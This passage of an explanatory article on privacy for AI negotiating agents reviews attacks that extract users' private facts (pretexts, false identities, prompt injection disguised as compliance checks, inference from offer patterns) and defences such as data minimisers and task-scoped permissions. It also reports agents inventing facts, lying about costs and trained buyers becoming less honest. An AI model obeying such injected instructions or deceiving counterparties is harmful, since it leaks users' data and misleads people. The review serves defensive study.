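On the travel tasks, the company's agent obtained the fact in 27.6% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 55.8% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 88.5% against GPT-5. Gomaa and colleagues tested seven models, all from 2025 or earlier, and concluded that more capable models leak more. GPT-5 fits that conclusion, since its travel plans were among the most complete. But the link is loose, because Grok 3 produced even more complete plans and leaked less often than GPT-5, in 68.0% of attempts.

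Pretexts worked more easily on facts that were closer to the task. In the insurance tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed 94% of the facts that the company could properly have received in less detail, 83% of those related to insurance but unnecessary, and 58% of those unrelated to it. The figures for buying a house were 91%, 78% and 72%. Health information leaked in 96% of attempts during insurance tasks and 50% during house purchases. Insurers often have a proper reason to ask about health, so their improper questions are harder to recognise.

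This makes pretexts hard to stop with a rule about types of information. An assistant that never discussed health couldn't arrange health insurance. Gomaa and colleagues also told two models to be careful and to consider whether each disclosure was necessary. The share of attempts in which the model disclosed the private fact fell from 67.2% to 43.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 27.6% to 16.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

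A counterparty can obtain private information by giving an ordinary reason for its request. In Liu's results, Gemma-4-31B supplied the last four digits of the user's social security number when a counterparty presented its request as a security check, even though the negotiation didn't require them. A website can get a similar result without a conversation if its form has a field for something the user never supplied. *GapLeak* (2026) examines this situation.

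### Claimed changes of circumstances

Sometimes the counterparty describes a situation in which the disclosure would be proper. Suppose the buyer tells Ana's assistant that he and Ana have just agreed a price and a collection time by phone, which would meet the condition for sharing her address. The assistant may apply the right norm to a false account. An experiment with AirGapAgent, a 2024 design for privacy-conscious assistants, tested this kind of claim.

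Counterparties' unsupported claims had little effect in SovereignNegotiation-Bench. False urgency changed the share of negotiations with a breach by 1 percentage point, and an invented rule did not change it. However, the counterparties remained strangers and followed a script.

Claims are more effective when they come with a false identity and some knowledge of the user. *SEA* (He, Han et al., 2026) used a language model to pose as a relative, a colleague or an official and adapt its story to the agent's replies. All 11 models tested acted on the false story in some tasks, and in the Chinese-language tasks the attacker's success rate ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against Qwen3-8B. These figures include unauthorised payments as well as leaked credentials, so they aren't leakage rates.

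The agents also rarely checked what they heard. In the easier tasks, they could contact the user's family, who would have denied the story. Yet no model in the Chinese-language tasks checked even a third of the claims it could have verified. Ana's assistant could check the buyer's claim about the phone call with one message to Ana.

### Instructions placed in messages

A counterparty can also send a message written as though it came from someone with authority over the assistant. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It works because the message enters the same context as the user's instructions, and the model has to determine which text to follow.

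In SovereignNegotiation-Bench, the injected instructions told the agent either to reveal identity details or to accept an offer. The 17 models followed these instructions in 5% to 57% of the negotiations in which they received them. The rates for individual models are imprecise. Qwen3.5-9B followed them in 57% of cases in the main run, but in 46% and 47% when Liu repeated the test. Injection still had a clear overall effect, raising the share of negotiations with a breach by 16 percentage points over the cooperative baseline, compared with 4 points for requests for private information. It also lowered faithful success for every model.

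Discretion in bargaining gave little protection against injected instructions. Gemma-4-26B-A4B stated the user's limit in only 2% of negotiations but followed a quarter of the injected instructions. Gemma-4-12B gave the user's home address and passport number in reply to a message disguised as an automated compliance check. It could do this only because both were in its context, although neither was needed for the negotiation.

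Adding a checklist of duties to Qwen3.5-9B's instructions, including a warning to distrust commands in the counterparty's messages, reduced its obedience to such commands from 57% to 20%. The share of negotiations in which it revealed something confidential fell only from 54% to 49%. A warning about injected commands does little to stop an agent from revealing secrets it was never commanded to reveal.

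Injection can also make an attack less effective. When He and colleagues added injected instructions to their false stories, the success rate rose from 16.9% to 42.5% against GPT-6 but fell from 35.0% to 15.6% against Claude Opus 4.6. The crude commands may have made the deception easier for Claude to detect.

### Inference from offers and timing

Even an assistant that never mentions the user's limit can reveal it by the way it bargains. Suppose Ana's assistant starts at 400 euros and then asks for 360, 340 and 330. Its concessions are 40, 20 and 10 euros, each half the previous one. If the pattern continues, the price will approach 320 and go no lower, so the buyer has found her reservation value.

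Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, studied this with simulated agents that follow a formula:

oₜ = o₁ + (θ − o₁) × (t/T)^α

Here o₁ is the opening price, θ is the private limit, T is the number of rounds, and α determines whether the agent concedes early or late. The offer oₜ moves from the opening price towards the limit as the round number t approaches T. A counterparty that knows T and α, perhaps from earlier dealings with the same software, can rearrange the formula to find the limit:

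θ = o₁ + (oₜ − o₁) × (T/t)^α

If Ana's assistant concedes evenly over four rounds, α is 1 and its first concession lowers the price from 400 to 380. After just that one concession, the buyer can calculate the price after the fourth round as 400 + (380 − 400) × 4 = 320.

Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations in which buyers had secret budgets between $2,000 and $8,000, and trained three standard prediction programs on the records. The programs estimated a new buyer's budget to within $300 about 82% to 83% of the time, compared with 10% for always guessing the middle of the range. All the simulated buyers followed the same formula, which made their budgets unusually easy to estimate. A language model's offers may be less regular, and Rani did not test any language models.

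Response times can reveal the limit too. Suppose Ana lets her assistant accept offers of 360 euros or more on its own but wants it to ask her about anything lower. If it answers an offer of 365 within seconds and an offer of 350 after an hour, the buyer can guess the lowest price it may accept without asking. Waiting the same time before every reply would hide this but slow the sale. Rani lists response time among the things a counterparty can observe, but does not separately measure how much it reveals.

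As a defence, Rani proposes adding a random amount to each offer. The random amounts are largest in the early rounds and shrink as the deal approaches, and no offer can exceed the buyer's budget. This reduced the accuracy of the three prediction programs to between 32.5% and 40.2%. A program that adapted to the randomised offers was 34.1% accurate, only slightly better than the same kind of program without that adaptation, at 32.5%.

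Randomising reduced the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 97.0% to 90.4%, and those that succeeded took about 43% longer. Buyers also paid more, with the final price rising from 89.0% to 90.8% of their budget. Someone with a budget of 5,000 dollars would pay 4,540 instead of 4,450. Rani treats this rise as a small improvement, but it is a loss for the buyer. With four times as much randomness, accuracy fell further, to 26.5%, but the same buyer would pay 4,770.

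Rani also proves that buyers with similar budgets produce offers that are hard to tell apart, provided the offers stop at a publicly known ceiling. In the experiments they stopped at the buyer's own budget, so the proof doesn't cover the version that produced these results. A patient counterparty might notice that the offers never pass a certain figure.

### What a disclosed limit costs

Liu measures the result of a negotiation with a normalised surplus:

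(v − r) / (v* − r)

In this formula, v is the agreed price, r is the user's reservation value, and v* is the best price an agent could have reached while following the user's instructions and keeping their secrets. For Ana, r is 320 euros, the least she would accept for her bicycle, and v* is 390, the most her buyer would pay. A sale at 355 scores (355 − 320) / (390 − 320) = 0.5, and a sale at 320 scores 0.

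Liu's rule-based program averaged 0.70. When Liu changed only one thing, adding a sentence that stated the reservation value, the average fell to 0.00. In Ana's sale, that would lower the price from 369 euros to 320. The loss is this large, however, because the counterparty is scripted to offer exactly the reservation value once it learns what that value is. The experiment therefore shows the most that a disclosure can cost a user who still gets an acceptable deal.

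Liu then added such a sentence to the first message from each of two small language models, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.5-4B. The model's share of the surplus fell by 0.30 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen in negotiations where the model had not already revealed the limit and a deal was reached both with and without the sentence. With 70 euros at stake, Ana would lose about 21 or 22 euros. Across all negotiations, the loss was smaller, at 0.21 for Gemma and 0.12 for Qwen, partly because the models had often disclosed the limit without the added sentence. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal also fell, by 18 percentage points for Gemma and 11 for Qwen.

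Real counterparties often make poor use of what they know. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of language models bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller each named a price at the same time and sent a message. As soon as the buyer's price reached the seller's, they traded at the midpoint.

With all five models, the seller received between 62% and 68% of the gain when the buyer knew the seller's limit and the seller didn't know the buyer's. Economic theory predicts that the buyer will take most of the gain in that case. When neither knew the other's limit, the seller received between 46% and 60%. On these figures, Ana would do better if the buyer knew about her 320 euros.

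This may be because sellers who didn't know the buyer's limit tended to start high, often above what the buyer could pay, and still finished ahead after making concessions. Buyers who knew the seller's limit made less aggressive opening offers and conceded more, perhaps because knowing a deal was possible made them more willing to settle. This is weak evidence for telling buyers the limit, because each model bargained only against a copy of itself and the researchers supplied the limit at the start, so the seller never weakened its position by announcing it.

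Newer models respond to such information in different ways. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that knew only whether a profitable deal was possible with agents that knew both sides' exact limits. Scores ranged from 0, for no deal, to 1, for an even split. Selling Ana's bicycle for 325 euros would score about 0.27. Exact information raised GPT-6 Sol's average from 0.71 to 0.83, but lowered GPT-5.1's by 0.20, to 0.57, and Grok 4.7's by 0.54, to 0.17. Both sides received the information, so the comparison doesn't show how much a user would lose from a one-sided leak. It does show that a model can bargain much harder when it knows the exact limits.

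Training can also teach a model to exploit the other side's private information. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to earn as much as possible as a buyer. When the trained buyer knew an untrained seller's limit, it reduced the price by about 45% of the available gain, or 32 euros in Ana's sale. When neither side knew the other's limit, the reduction was 12% or 21%, depending on the training method. The buyer had trained with knowledge of the seller's limit, so practice may explain part of the difference. The buyer also became less honest. In a separate test, its advantage almost disappeared when the agents could exchange prices but not messages. A company that negotiates thousands of similar deals has good reason to train its agent this way, so Ana can't assume that a buyer's agent will fail to use what it learns.

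## Working out what the task needs

A counterparty can't get a fact out of an assistant that doesn't have it and can't look it up or infer it. The first defence is therefore to work out the necessary set, which is the smallest set of facts, in the least revealing form, that still lets the assistant do the task. The user or the developer should do this before the conversation starts, because almost any fact can look helpful once the counterparty is asking questions.

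### Finding the necessary set

The procedure starts with a sentence that names the task, the recipient and the purpose, such as "Agree a price and a collection time with a stranger who answers Ana's listing, so that she gets at least her minimum." That sentence rules out many facts the assistant doesn't need and makes clear when the job is over, whereas "Help Ana with her bicycle" rules out nothing. If an errand has two recipients, such as a buyer and a removal firm, each needs its own sentence and its own set of facts.

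Then take every fact the assistant could reach and ask four questions about it:

1. Does the task fail without it? A fact that would only make the messages friendlier or fuller stays out.
2. Would a less specific form do, such as a district in place of an address?
3. Must the assistant say it to the recipient, or only use it to decide something?
4. At what stage does the assistant need it?

The third question is easy to overlook because ordinary permissions don't distinguish between using a fact and disclosing it. Erdogan and colleagues give the example of a buyer who hopes to pay 500 dollars but would pay up to 1,000. The buyer's agent needs the higher figure to decide whether to accept, make a counteroffer or walk away. A seller's agent that learned this figure would know how far it could raise the price. Since a language model can write anything it can read, a fact it must use but never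 disclose needs more protection than an instruction not to reveal it.

The fourth question matters because most enquiries don't lead to a sale. If twenty people write about the bicycle and one buys it, an assistant that has Ana's address from the start risks revealing it in nineteen conversations for no benefit.

Here are the answers for everything that Ana's assistant could see.

| Fact | Does the sale fail without it? | Least revealing form that works | Said or only used | When |
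|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking price | Yes | 400 euros | Said | From the start |
| Reservation value | Yes, because something must judge the offers | A yes or no to each offer | Only used | When an offer arrives |
| Home address | Yes | The district at first, then the full address | Said | Full address only after Ana has agreed a price and a time |
| Phone number | No, if the buyer can send messages through the site | None | Neither | Only if messages fail on the day |
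| Calendar | Partly | Two or three free times, without the entries around them | Said | Once the price is settled |
| Moving date | No, if the free times all fall before the move | None | Neither | Never |
| Bank details | Only if the buyer pays by transfer | The account number, without the balance or past payments | Said | After the deal |
| Receipt | Only if he asks for proof of ownership | A copy with the price and card details covered | Said | When he asks |
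| Medical reason | No | None | Neither | Never |

A fact can shape the task without entering the assistant's context. For example, Ana uses the moving date herself to choose the collection times, and the assistant gets only the times.

The reservation value is the only fact in the table that the assistant must use but never disclose. A separate component could hold it and answer only yes or no to each offer. If Ana is willing to be interrupted, she could more simply let the assistant accept 360 euros or more and have it ask her about anything lower, so it never needs to know that her limit is 320. A buyer who tricks the assistant into revealing its limit then learns only 360, although the pattern of Ana's answers to lower offers could still reveal her true limit.

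### How little a model can work with

Anyone who fills in such a table is partly guessing about the first two questions. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, replaced the guess with a search. They took prompts that people had written to chatbots, marked the personal details, and looked for the least revealing version of each prompt that still produced a good answer. For every detail there were three choices: keep it, make it less specific ("a city in the U.S." for New York) or remove it and leave a placeholder. In symbols, the search tries to

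maximise Priv(τ(x; a)) subject to Util(R(F(τ(x; a)))) ≥ γ.

Here x is the prompt, a is the list of choices and τ applies them. F is the model's answer, R replaces any stand-ins in the answer with the original details, and γ is the lowest acceptable quality.

With three choices for each detail, Ana's nine facts would allow 3⁹ = 19,683 versions, so the order of the search matters. The program first tests each detail by itself, and keeps it if the answer fails both when the detail is missing and when it is less specific. It then starts from the version that hides the most and restores details one step at a time, always trying next the version that seems to reveal least. It stops at the first version whose answer passes. A small model, trained to judge which of two versions reveals more, sets the order. It agreed with human raters 71% of the time, and 89% where the raters largely agreed with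 each other. For open-ended prompts, GPT-4o decided whether the new answer met the user's needs as well as the original did.

Zhou and colleagues also asked the models to make the same choices directly, without a search. The table compares the two methods on 176 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users made public.

| Model | Removed by search | Kept by search | Removed by the model's own choice | Kept by the model's own choice |
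|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.9% | 7.1% | 13.8% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.2% | 7.9% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.5% | 12.6% | 2.4% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.0% | 13.0% | 51.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.3% | 16.9% | 1.2% | 44.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 68.4% | 15.6% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.9% | 22.4% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| EXAONE Deep 32B | 54.3% | 26.3% | 21.8% | 2.1% |
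| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.8% | 79.3% | no usable output | no usable output |

With a second collection of chat prompts included, the search could remove 85.7% of details for GPT-5 and 19.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, and it made the rest less specific. Whether a detail is needed therefore depends on the model as well as the task, and the most capable models generally needed the fewest details. It also depends on the kind of detail. For GPT-5, the search removed 94% of the names in the ShareGPT prompts but only 69% of the places, presumably because advice about a trip or a job often depends on its location.

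The models were bad at judging which details they needed. GPT-4.1 made 96% of the details less specific, when it could have done without 80% of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have kept nearly two thirds. Asking an assistant which details it needs is therefore unreliable. It is better to remove a detail, run the task on test data and check whether the result gets worse.

These percentages need careful interpretation when the assistant is dealing with an outside party, because the chatbot's answer went back to the person who wrote the prompt, and the program had restored the hidden details before GPT-4o judged the answer. A high figure therefore means only that the model didn't have to see a detail, not that the task could do without it. The buyer eventually needs Ana's address, but the model could leave a blank in its message for ordinary software to fill in.

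The results for exam questions are a less reliable guide to real needs. On medical questions, the search removed 95% of the health details for GPT-5, and the model still chose the right answer. But Zhou and colleagues had kept only questions that all nine models answered correctly five times out of five, and they acknowledge that some may have been in the training data. A model that has memorized an exam question can answer it without the patient's symptoms, which an assistant working for a doctor would need.

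### What extra information does in a negotiation

Ana might also wonder whether to give her assistant information about the buyer. Erdogan and colleagues tested this in bargaining over a single price and in two other kinds of market, each time varying how much each agent knew about the other side's values.

In one game, two agents swapped units of two goods. When each knew only which good the other preferred, pairs of GPT-6 Sol agents achieved 97.7% of the greatest possible combined gain. When they knew exactly how much the other valued each good, they achieved 90.8%, because they used the extra detail to make counteroffers that increased their own gain but reduced the combined gain. In markets that gave the second agent more room to do this, these counteroffers rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 72.1% to 85.6% with exact values, which helped it find better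 swaps.

The less specific form was not enough for complicated trades. With ten goods to exchange, exact values improved the result for nine of the ten models, and GPT-5.1's result rose from 63.8% to 80.4%. Ana's sale is closer to the simple case because a bicycle has one price. An assistant negotiating a supply contract with a dozen terms may need much more detail about what each side values.

Erdogan and colleagues mostly judge these results as a market designer would, by the combined gain or by how evenly the two sides share it. Ana cares about her own gain, which can grow while the total shrinks. With GPT-6 Sol, in the markets that favoured the second agent, exact information raised that agent's gain by 11.1 percentage points and cut the other agent's by 22.5. So the finding that coarse information often works better isn't a reason for Ana to avoid learning about her buyer.

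It does help her to see what she risks by telling the buyer about herself. In a further test with auctions, every agent knew how the buyers and sellers ranked, and some also learned the exact values and costs. The sellers' share of the gains fell with all four models tested when only the buyers had the exact figures, and rose when only the sellers had them. But who makes the offer can matter as much as who has the information. In bargaining limited to one offer and one reply, sellers who alone knew the buyer's limit were compared with agents that knew only whether a deal was possible. The informed sellers did better with all ten models when they made the offer, but with nine of the ten they gained nothing or did worse when the buyer made it.

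### The cost of supplying too little

An assistant can also be given too few facts, and the task may then fail. In one negotiation that Erdogan and colleagues reproduce, an item cost the seller $22.40 and was worth $26.60 to the buyer. The seller's agent falsely claimed that $25 was below its cost. The buyer's agent had no information about that cost and took the claim into account, but it wouldn't go above $26. The seller refused, and both lost a deal that would have left them better off.

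Sometimes an agent can make up for missing facts by asking, but this takes time. Extending the conversation from two messages to twelve raised GPT-5.1's share of the possible gains by 30.6 percentage points when agents knew nothing about each other's preferences, but by only 2.8 points when they already had the exact values. Similarly, an assistant that lacks facts may keep asking its user questions. A user who has to approve every collection time may give the assistant the whole calendar to stop the interruptions.

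An assistant may also fill in missing information with something false. During the keyboard sale, Muse had no information about whether Robb was at home but told the buyer that he was. Erdogan and colleagues instructed their trading agents never to invent missing values and not to repeat an unanswered question, which suggests they expected both problems.

Withholding a fact works better if the assistant has something true to say in its place. A buyer will probably ask why Ana is selling her bicycle. If her assistant has no reason to give, it may make up a plausible one, such as that she has bought a new bicycle. Ana can prevent this by telling it in advance to say that she prefers not to discuss her reasons but will answer any question about the bicycle's condition.

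However, more information doesn't always prevent a bad decision. In 180 negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 was given its own limit but not the other side's exact limit, and it tried to accept a loss-making offer 13 times. In 11 of those cases, it first wrote an explanation that recommended rejecting the offer. The agent failed to apply a limit it already had, which is a reason to let simple software check offers against Ana's minimum.

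### Who decides what is appropriate

The user is the obvious person to answer the four questions, and Ana's answers should normally stand when the facts are about her. If she is happy for buyers to hear about her knee, the assistant has no reason to be stricter. Her preferences carry less weight when the facts concern someone else, such as the sister whose divorce came up in an email. A better guide in that case is what people who confide in a relative can reasonably expect to happen to the information.

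People's preferences also differ more than a single default setting can capture. Zhou and colleagues had at least five people judge which of two versions of a prompt revealed more. In over half the comparisons, fewer than 80% of the judges agreed.

In a company, the employee who gives the instruction often isn't entitled to decide what may be shared. A buyer for a manufacturer may see no harm in telling one supplier what another charges, but the company's policy or contracts may forbid it. That policy is a less trustworthy guide when the company writes it to suit itself. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) notes that rules on data minimisation usually depend on a purpose, which companies define as broadly as "improving services". It proposes tying the limit to the task the user authorised, but concedes that it is hard to work out what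 data a request in everyday language requires.

When these authorities conflict, one workable order is for the law to set the outer limit and company policy to narrow it for people acting on the company's behalf. Within those limits, users can decide how information about themselves is used. Social norms apply where a user has expressed no wish, and they protect people who had no say in the task.

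### Legal standards of necessity

Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. Because the data must be adequate, supplying too little can also breach the rule. The regulation doesn't cover purely personal or household activities, which probably include Ana's sale, but it binds the company that runs her assistant. It covers only information about people, so it would not protect a manufacturer's reservation value.

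The American rule for health information is narrower. Under the Privacy Rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), health insurers, most healthcare providers and their contractors must make reasonable efforts to use, disclose and request only the minimum information necessary for the purpose. They must also work out which staff need which kinds of information, which is similar to drawing up the table for Ana's assistant. If a clinic's assistant books a taxi for a patient, the driver needs a name, a pickup time and perhaps a note about a wheelchair, but not the diagnosis. The minimum-necessary rule doesn't apply when a provider sends records to another provider for treatment, or when the patient has signed an authorisation. HIPAA also doesn't restrict what Ana tells a buyer about her own knee.

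Regulators have started to apply these ideas to agents. In *ICO tech futures: Agentic AI* (January 2026), the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists several risks that bear on the necessary set. Organisations may define an agent's purposes too broadly so that it can take on open-ended tasks, and the agent may process more personal information than its instructions require. As an example of poor implementation, the ICO describes connecting an agent to databases that its task doesn't need. It also stresses that organisations remain responsible for the agents they deploy, and that the choice of data and tools affects how the law applies. The legal blog Inside Privacy points out that the report is expressly not formal guidance. It shows how the regulator is thinking but doesn't give developers a test for compliance.

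None of these standards specifies how broadly to define the purpose, so the wording of the sentence at the start of the procedure also largely determines what the standards allow.

### Is necessity the same as privacy?

Researchers who test language models often cite contextual integrity but measure something simpler, such as whether the model disclosed facts that the task didn't require. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue in *Position* that this misuses the theory. They treat appropriate flow, social norms, the five parameters and ethical assessment as its essential parts. Under the last of these, anyone judging a flow that breaks existing norms must first consider who gains and loses, what happens to values such as fairness, and whether the flow serves the purposes of the setting.

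Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reviewed nine works on language models. Seven described information flows with all five parameters, but only one treated privacy as appropriate flow. The others treated it as secrecy, data minimisation or compliance with rules. None of the nine based its judgements on norms in the theory's sense or carried out the ethical assessment. Some substituted the law for norms, although photographing a stranger on a train can be legal and still violate that person's privacy. Others used surveys of people's preferences, but doctors who report certain diseases to the authorities serve public health even if their patients dislike it.

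The criticism also applies to the procedure for Ana's bicycle, because whether a disclosure is necessary doesn't settle whether it is appropriate. Suppose a buyer refuses to go ahead unless he hears why she is selling. The sale now fails without the medical reason, so that reason would pass the first question, yet the buyer is no more entitled to it than before. Conversely, a seller may properly mention an unnecessary fact to be friendly. The procedure therefore needs a veto. If the task requires a flow that would be inappropriate, the assistant should stop and ask the user, who may prefer to lose the sale.

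The argument for using only part of the theory is that even a crude version can prevent disclosures. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu partly agree. They write that the existing work isn't obsolete and that pieces of the framework may be useful outside the theory, provided researchers don't claim to have preserved privacy in its full sense. *Need to Know* (2026) describes a method for rewriting queries before they reach a remote model. It sorts sensitive details into essential and non-essential ones for a single recipient, and acknowledges that this flattens norms that depend on roles, purposes and degrees.

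Some evidence suggests that the simplified version works. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, had models reason about which of a user's details were appropriate to share, then trained them on about 700 artificial examples. The training substantially reduced inappropriate disclosures without making the models less useful, and the improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, a benchmark with human annotations. But PrivacyLens is among the nine works that Shvartzshnaider and Duddu criticise, partly because it draws its norms from regulations and surveys. Lan's result shows that models can learn to follow such labels more closely, but it can't settle the dispute over whether the labels are right.

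Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) make a related complaint about tools that apply one standard everywhere. In *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, they examined 31 papers on protecting what users write to chatbots. More than three quarters proposed a single method for every use, and over half didn't discuss its limitations. All 11 public tools they found were also for general use. They are concerned with hiding information from the company that runs the model, but their recommendation to evaluate each tool in the setting where people will use it applies equally to hiding information from counterparties. Ana's table would be wrong even for the same bicycle if the buyer were her next-door neighbour, who already knows the address and has probably seen her limping.

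## Scoping: limiting data and sources to one task

Scoping applies the list of needs by limiting which data and sources the assistant gets for one task. Knowing that a bicycle sale doesn't require Ana's medical history doesn't protect that history if it is still in the assistant's context. Ana could scope the task by hand, opening a new conversation and pasting in only the asking price. Few people would do this for every errand, so researchers have looked for ways to automate it.

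### AirGapAgent

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) divides the work between two language models. Before the conversation with the counterparty begins, the minimiser receives the user's task and all the user's data, and selects the data the task calls for. The conversational model then talks to the counterparty with access to only the selected data. If the counterparty asks for anything else, the request goes to the user, who can approve that one item. The name comes from air-gapping, the practice of keeping a secure computer physically unconnected to any network.

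In symbols, let t be the task, U all the user's data and q the counterparty's message. The minimiser M selects the subset

U_min = M(t, U),

and the conversational model A replies with

A(q, t, U_min).

An assistant without the filter would reply with A(q, t, U). Both models also receive a general directive, such as to share only what the goal requires. Because q doesn't appear in the first formula, nothing the counterparty writes can change the selection. Even if the counterparty fully deceives the conversational model, the model can reveal only what U_min contains or implies.

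Suppose Ana's task t is "Agree a price of at least 360 euros for the bicycle, and ask me about lower offers", and U holds the nine facts on her phone. A good minimiser would return

M(t, U) = {asking price}.

If the buyer now falsely claims that he and Ana agreed a deal by phone and asks for her address, the assistant doesn't have it and has to ask Ana, who knows there was no call. Once she has actually agreed a price, arranging the collection becomes a new task, so the minimiser runs again and this time lets the address through.

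To test the design, Bagdasarian and colleagues used a language model to invent 20 people with 26 facts each, such as age, allergies and social security number. An agent helped these people with eight tasks, including booking a restaurant table, answering a recruiter and preparing for a doctor's appointment. In each task, the counterparty asked about every fact, once plainly and once with a story that seemed to justify the disclosure. In one story, aliens have invaded and will attack the Earth unless the agent reveals the user's age. The researchers call the use of such stories context hijacking.

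The table gives the results for Gemini Ultra on multiple-choice questions. Protection is the share of improper questions for which the agent did not reveal the fact, and utility is the share of proper questions that the agent answered correctly.

| Measure | Easier set, no filter | Easier set, filter | Full set, no filter | Full set, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection, plain question | 94.4% | 97.2% | 88.5% | 96.8% |
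| Protection, question with a story | 45.2% | 96.7% | 33.1% | 93.2% |
| Utility, plain question | 98.9% | 88.7% | 91.6% | 83.9% |

The paper's summary reports a fall from 94% to 45%, compared with 97% for the filtered agent, but these figures come from an easier set of 20 facts and six tasks. On the full set, the unfiltered agent revealed two thirds of the private facts in response to a single manipulative question. The filter prevented most of these leaks on both sets, but it also withheld facts that the tasks needed. On the easier set, utility for plain questions fell by about 10 percentage points. In practice, each missing fact would either make the task fail or require the assistant to ask the user. The experiment had no user to ask, so it doesn't show how often the assistant would interrupt Ana.

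When the agent wrote its own answers, protection against the stories was lower, at 84.2% on the full set. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, which required the exact words "Refuse to answer". The minimiser always withheld whether the user had a pet when the task didn't need it, yet the written answers about pets scored only 30%. The agent must have guessed or refused in other words, since it didn't have the fact.

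The minimiser is also a language model, and it makes mistakes. It never let through a social security number, but it let through the user's exercise hours in 60% of cases where the task didn't need them, and the user's age in 50%. Gemini Ultra also wrote the labels that defined which questions were proper, so the scores partly measure how consistent the model is with its own labels.

The minimiser works better when the user describes the task precisely. When the description gave only a general area, such as health care or recommendations, the share of private facts it kept out fell from 89.6% to 56.9%. A description as vague as "Help Ana with her bicycle" would probably cause the same problem.

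### Later tests of filtering

The invented people's data came in labelled fields, and the minimiser decided yes or no for each. Real information is harder to separate. An email about the collection time may also mention the knee operation, and a whole calendar is too much when the buyer needs only three free times. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) makes this objection and adds that an assistant may need private data, such as past spending, to work out what its user would like.

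In the benchmark by Gomaa and colleagues, the same work tested a yes-or-no filter against company agents that used pretexts. The attacks succeeded 67.3% of the time, compared with 5.5% when two firewalls protected the assistant. One firewall makes the user's data less specific, and the other converts incoming messages into a fixed format. The comparison exaggerates the weakness of filtering, because the filter had no help against manipulative messages. But once the filter correctly decides that an insurance task needs health information, a company agent can still use a pretext about health to try to obtain it.

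Zharmagambetov and colleagues also tried having GPT-4o remove unneeded details from the chats and emails before their web agents started work. They found the results unsatisfactory and relied mainly on an instruction with worked examples. When Zhou and colleagues had models choose what to withhold without a search, the models revealed too much and sometimes hid a detail the answer depended on.

AirGapAgent's counterparties asked only one question each. *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025) used an automated attacker that kept the conversation going and adapted to the replies. The attacker succeeded up to 75% of the time when the fact was private only in certain settings, often by collecting fragments that seemed harmless separately. Longer conversations don't weaken the filter's protection of a fact that U_min neither contains nor implies, but they make it more important to check what the selected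 facts imply together. For example, if every collection time Ana's assistant offers falls before the 28th, a buyer who keeps asking may guess that she is moving.

### Permissions that end with the task

AirGapAgent assumes the data sits in one store and passes through the minimiser. Many assistants instead open mailboxes, files and websites as they work, so a filter at the start can't cover everything they will read, and the limit has to apply at the source.

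Online services commonly use OAuth, a standard that lets a user connect an outside program to an account without handing over the password. The user approves scopes, such as reading mail or making payments, and the program receives a token that grants them. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that these scopes are too broad for agents because they specify a type of operation without its details. For example, a payment token doesn't specify whom to pay or how much. The paper proposes authorising only the particular server calls that the user's request implies. A language model translates the request once into a restricted format, and ordinary code then checks the calls. A counterparty can't persuade that code to make an exception, but the translation could still be wrong.

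Cai, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Who Grants the Agent Power?*, describe a similar system for phones called AgentSentry. It turns the user's request into temporary rules of the form

(agent, resource, operation, context) → allow or deny,

where the context identifies the task and how long the rule lasts. The system checks every action against the rules, blocks anything that no rule allows, and cancels the rules when the task ends. For Ana's collection, one rule might let the assistant read her free times until the buyer has confirmed. With no rule for her mailbox, the assistant couldn't open it.

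In a demonstration of AgentSentry, a user asks an agent to register for an app and fetch the verification code from an email, where an attacker has added an instruction to forward the user's private messages. Without AgentSentry, the agent follows the instruction. With it, the agent can read messages from the app's domain but can't send any, so it completes the registration and the attack fails. This is a single demonstration, and the attack depended on sending messages, which the task didn't require. An assistant that negotiates has to send messages, and permission to send them doesn't limit what it writes.

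The rules are also hard to write in advance. Kochar and colleagues list as an open problem how to give an agent minimal privileges without burdening the user when nobody yet knows exactly what data the task will require. If the rules are too narrow, the assistant keeps stopping to ask, and Ana may choose "Allow Always", as Robb did.

A simpler method is to give the assistant its own accounts. A user returning a purchase might give the agent only the item, the date and the reason, but if the agent works in the user's normal shopping account, it can still open the full order history and payment details, as *GapLeak* points out. A new selling account and email address for Ana's bicycle would contain only this sale. Separate accounts aren't always possible, however, because a shopper has to return an order through the account used to place it.

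When the agent must use an account full of private material, software on the user's device can hide parts of the screen. *CAPED* (Shen and Xu, 2026) does this for agents that work from phone screenshots. It works out what the task requires, identifies the elements on the screen, and masks private content the task doesn't need before the screenshot leaves the phone. It reduced accidental exposure but still made the agent somewhat worse at its tasks in a broader test.

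*Minim* (2026) keeps, generalises or removes each element of an interface, such as a button or a piece of text. It kept 12.0% of elements and scored 0.101 on its measure of leakage. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general language model prompted to do the same job, kept 27.6% and scored 0.206. The language models in the comparison were slightly better at preserving what the task needed.

### Sources an agent may use and sources it can open

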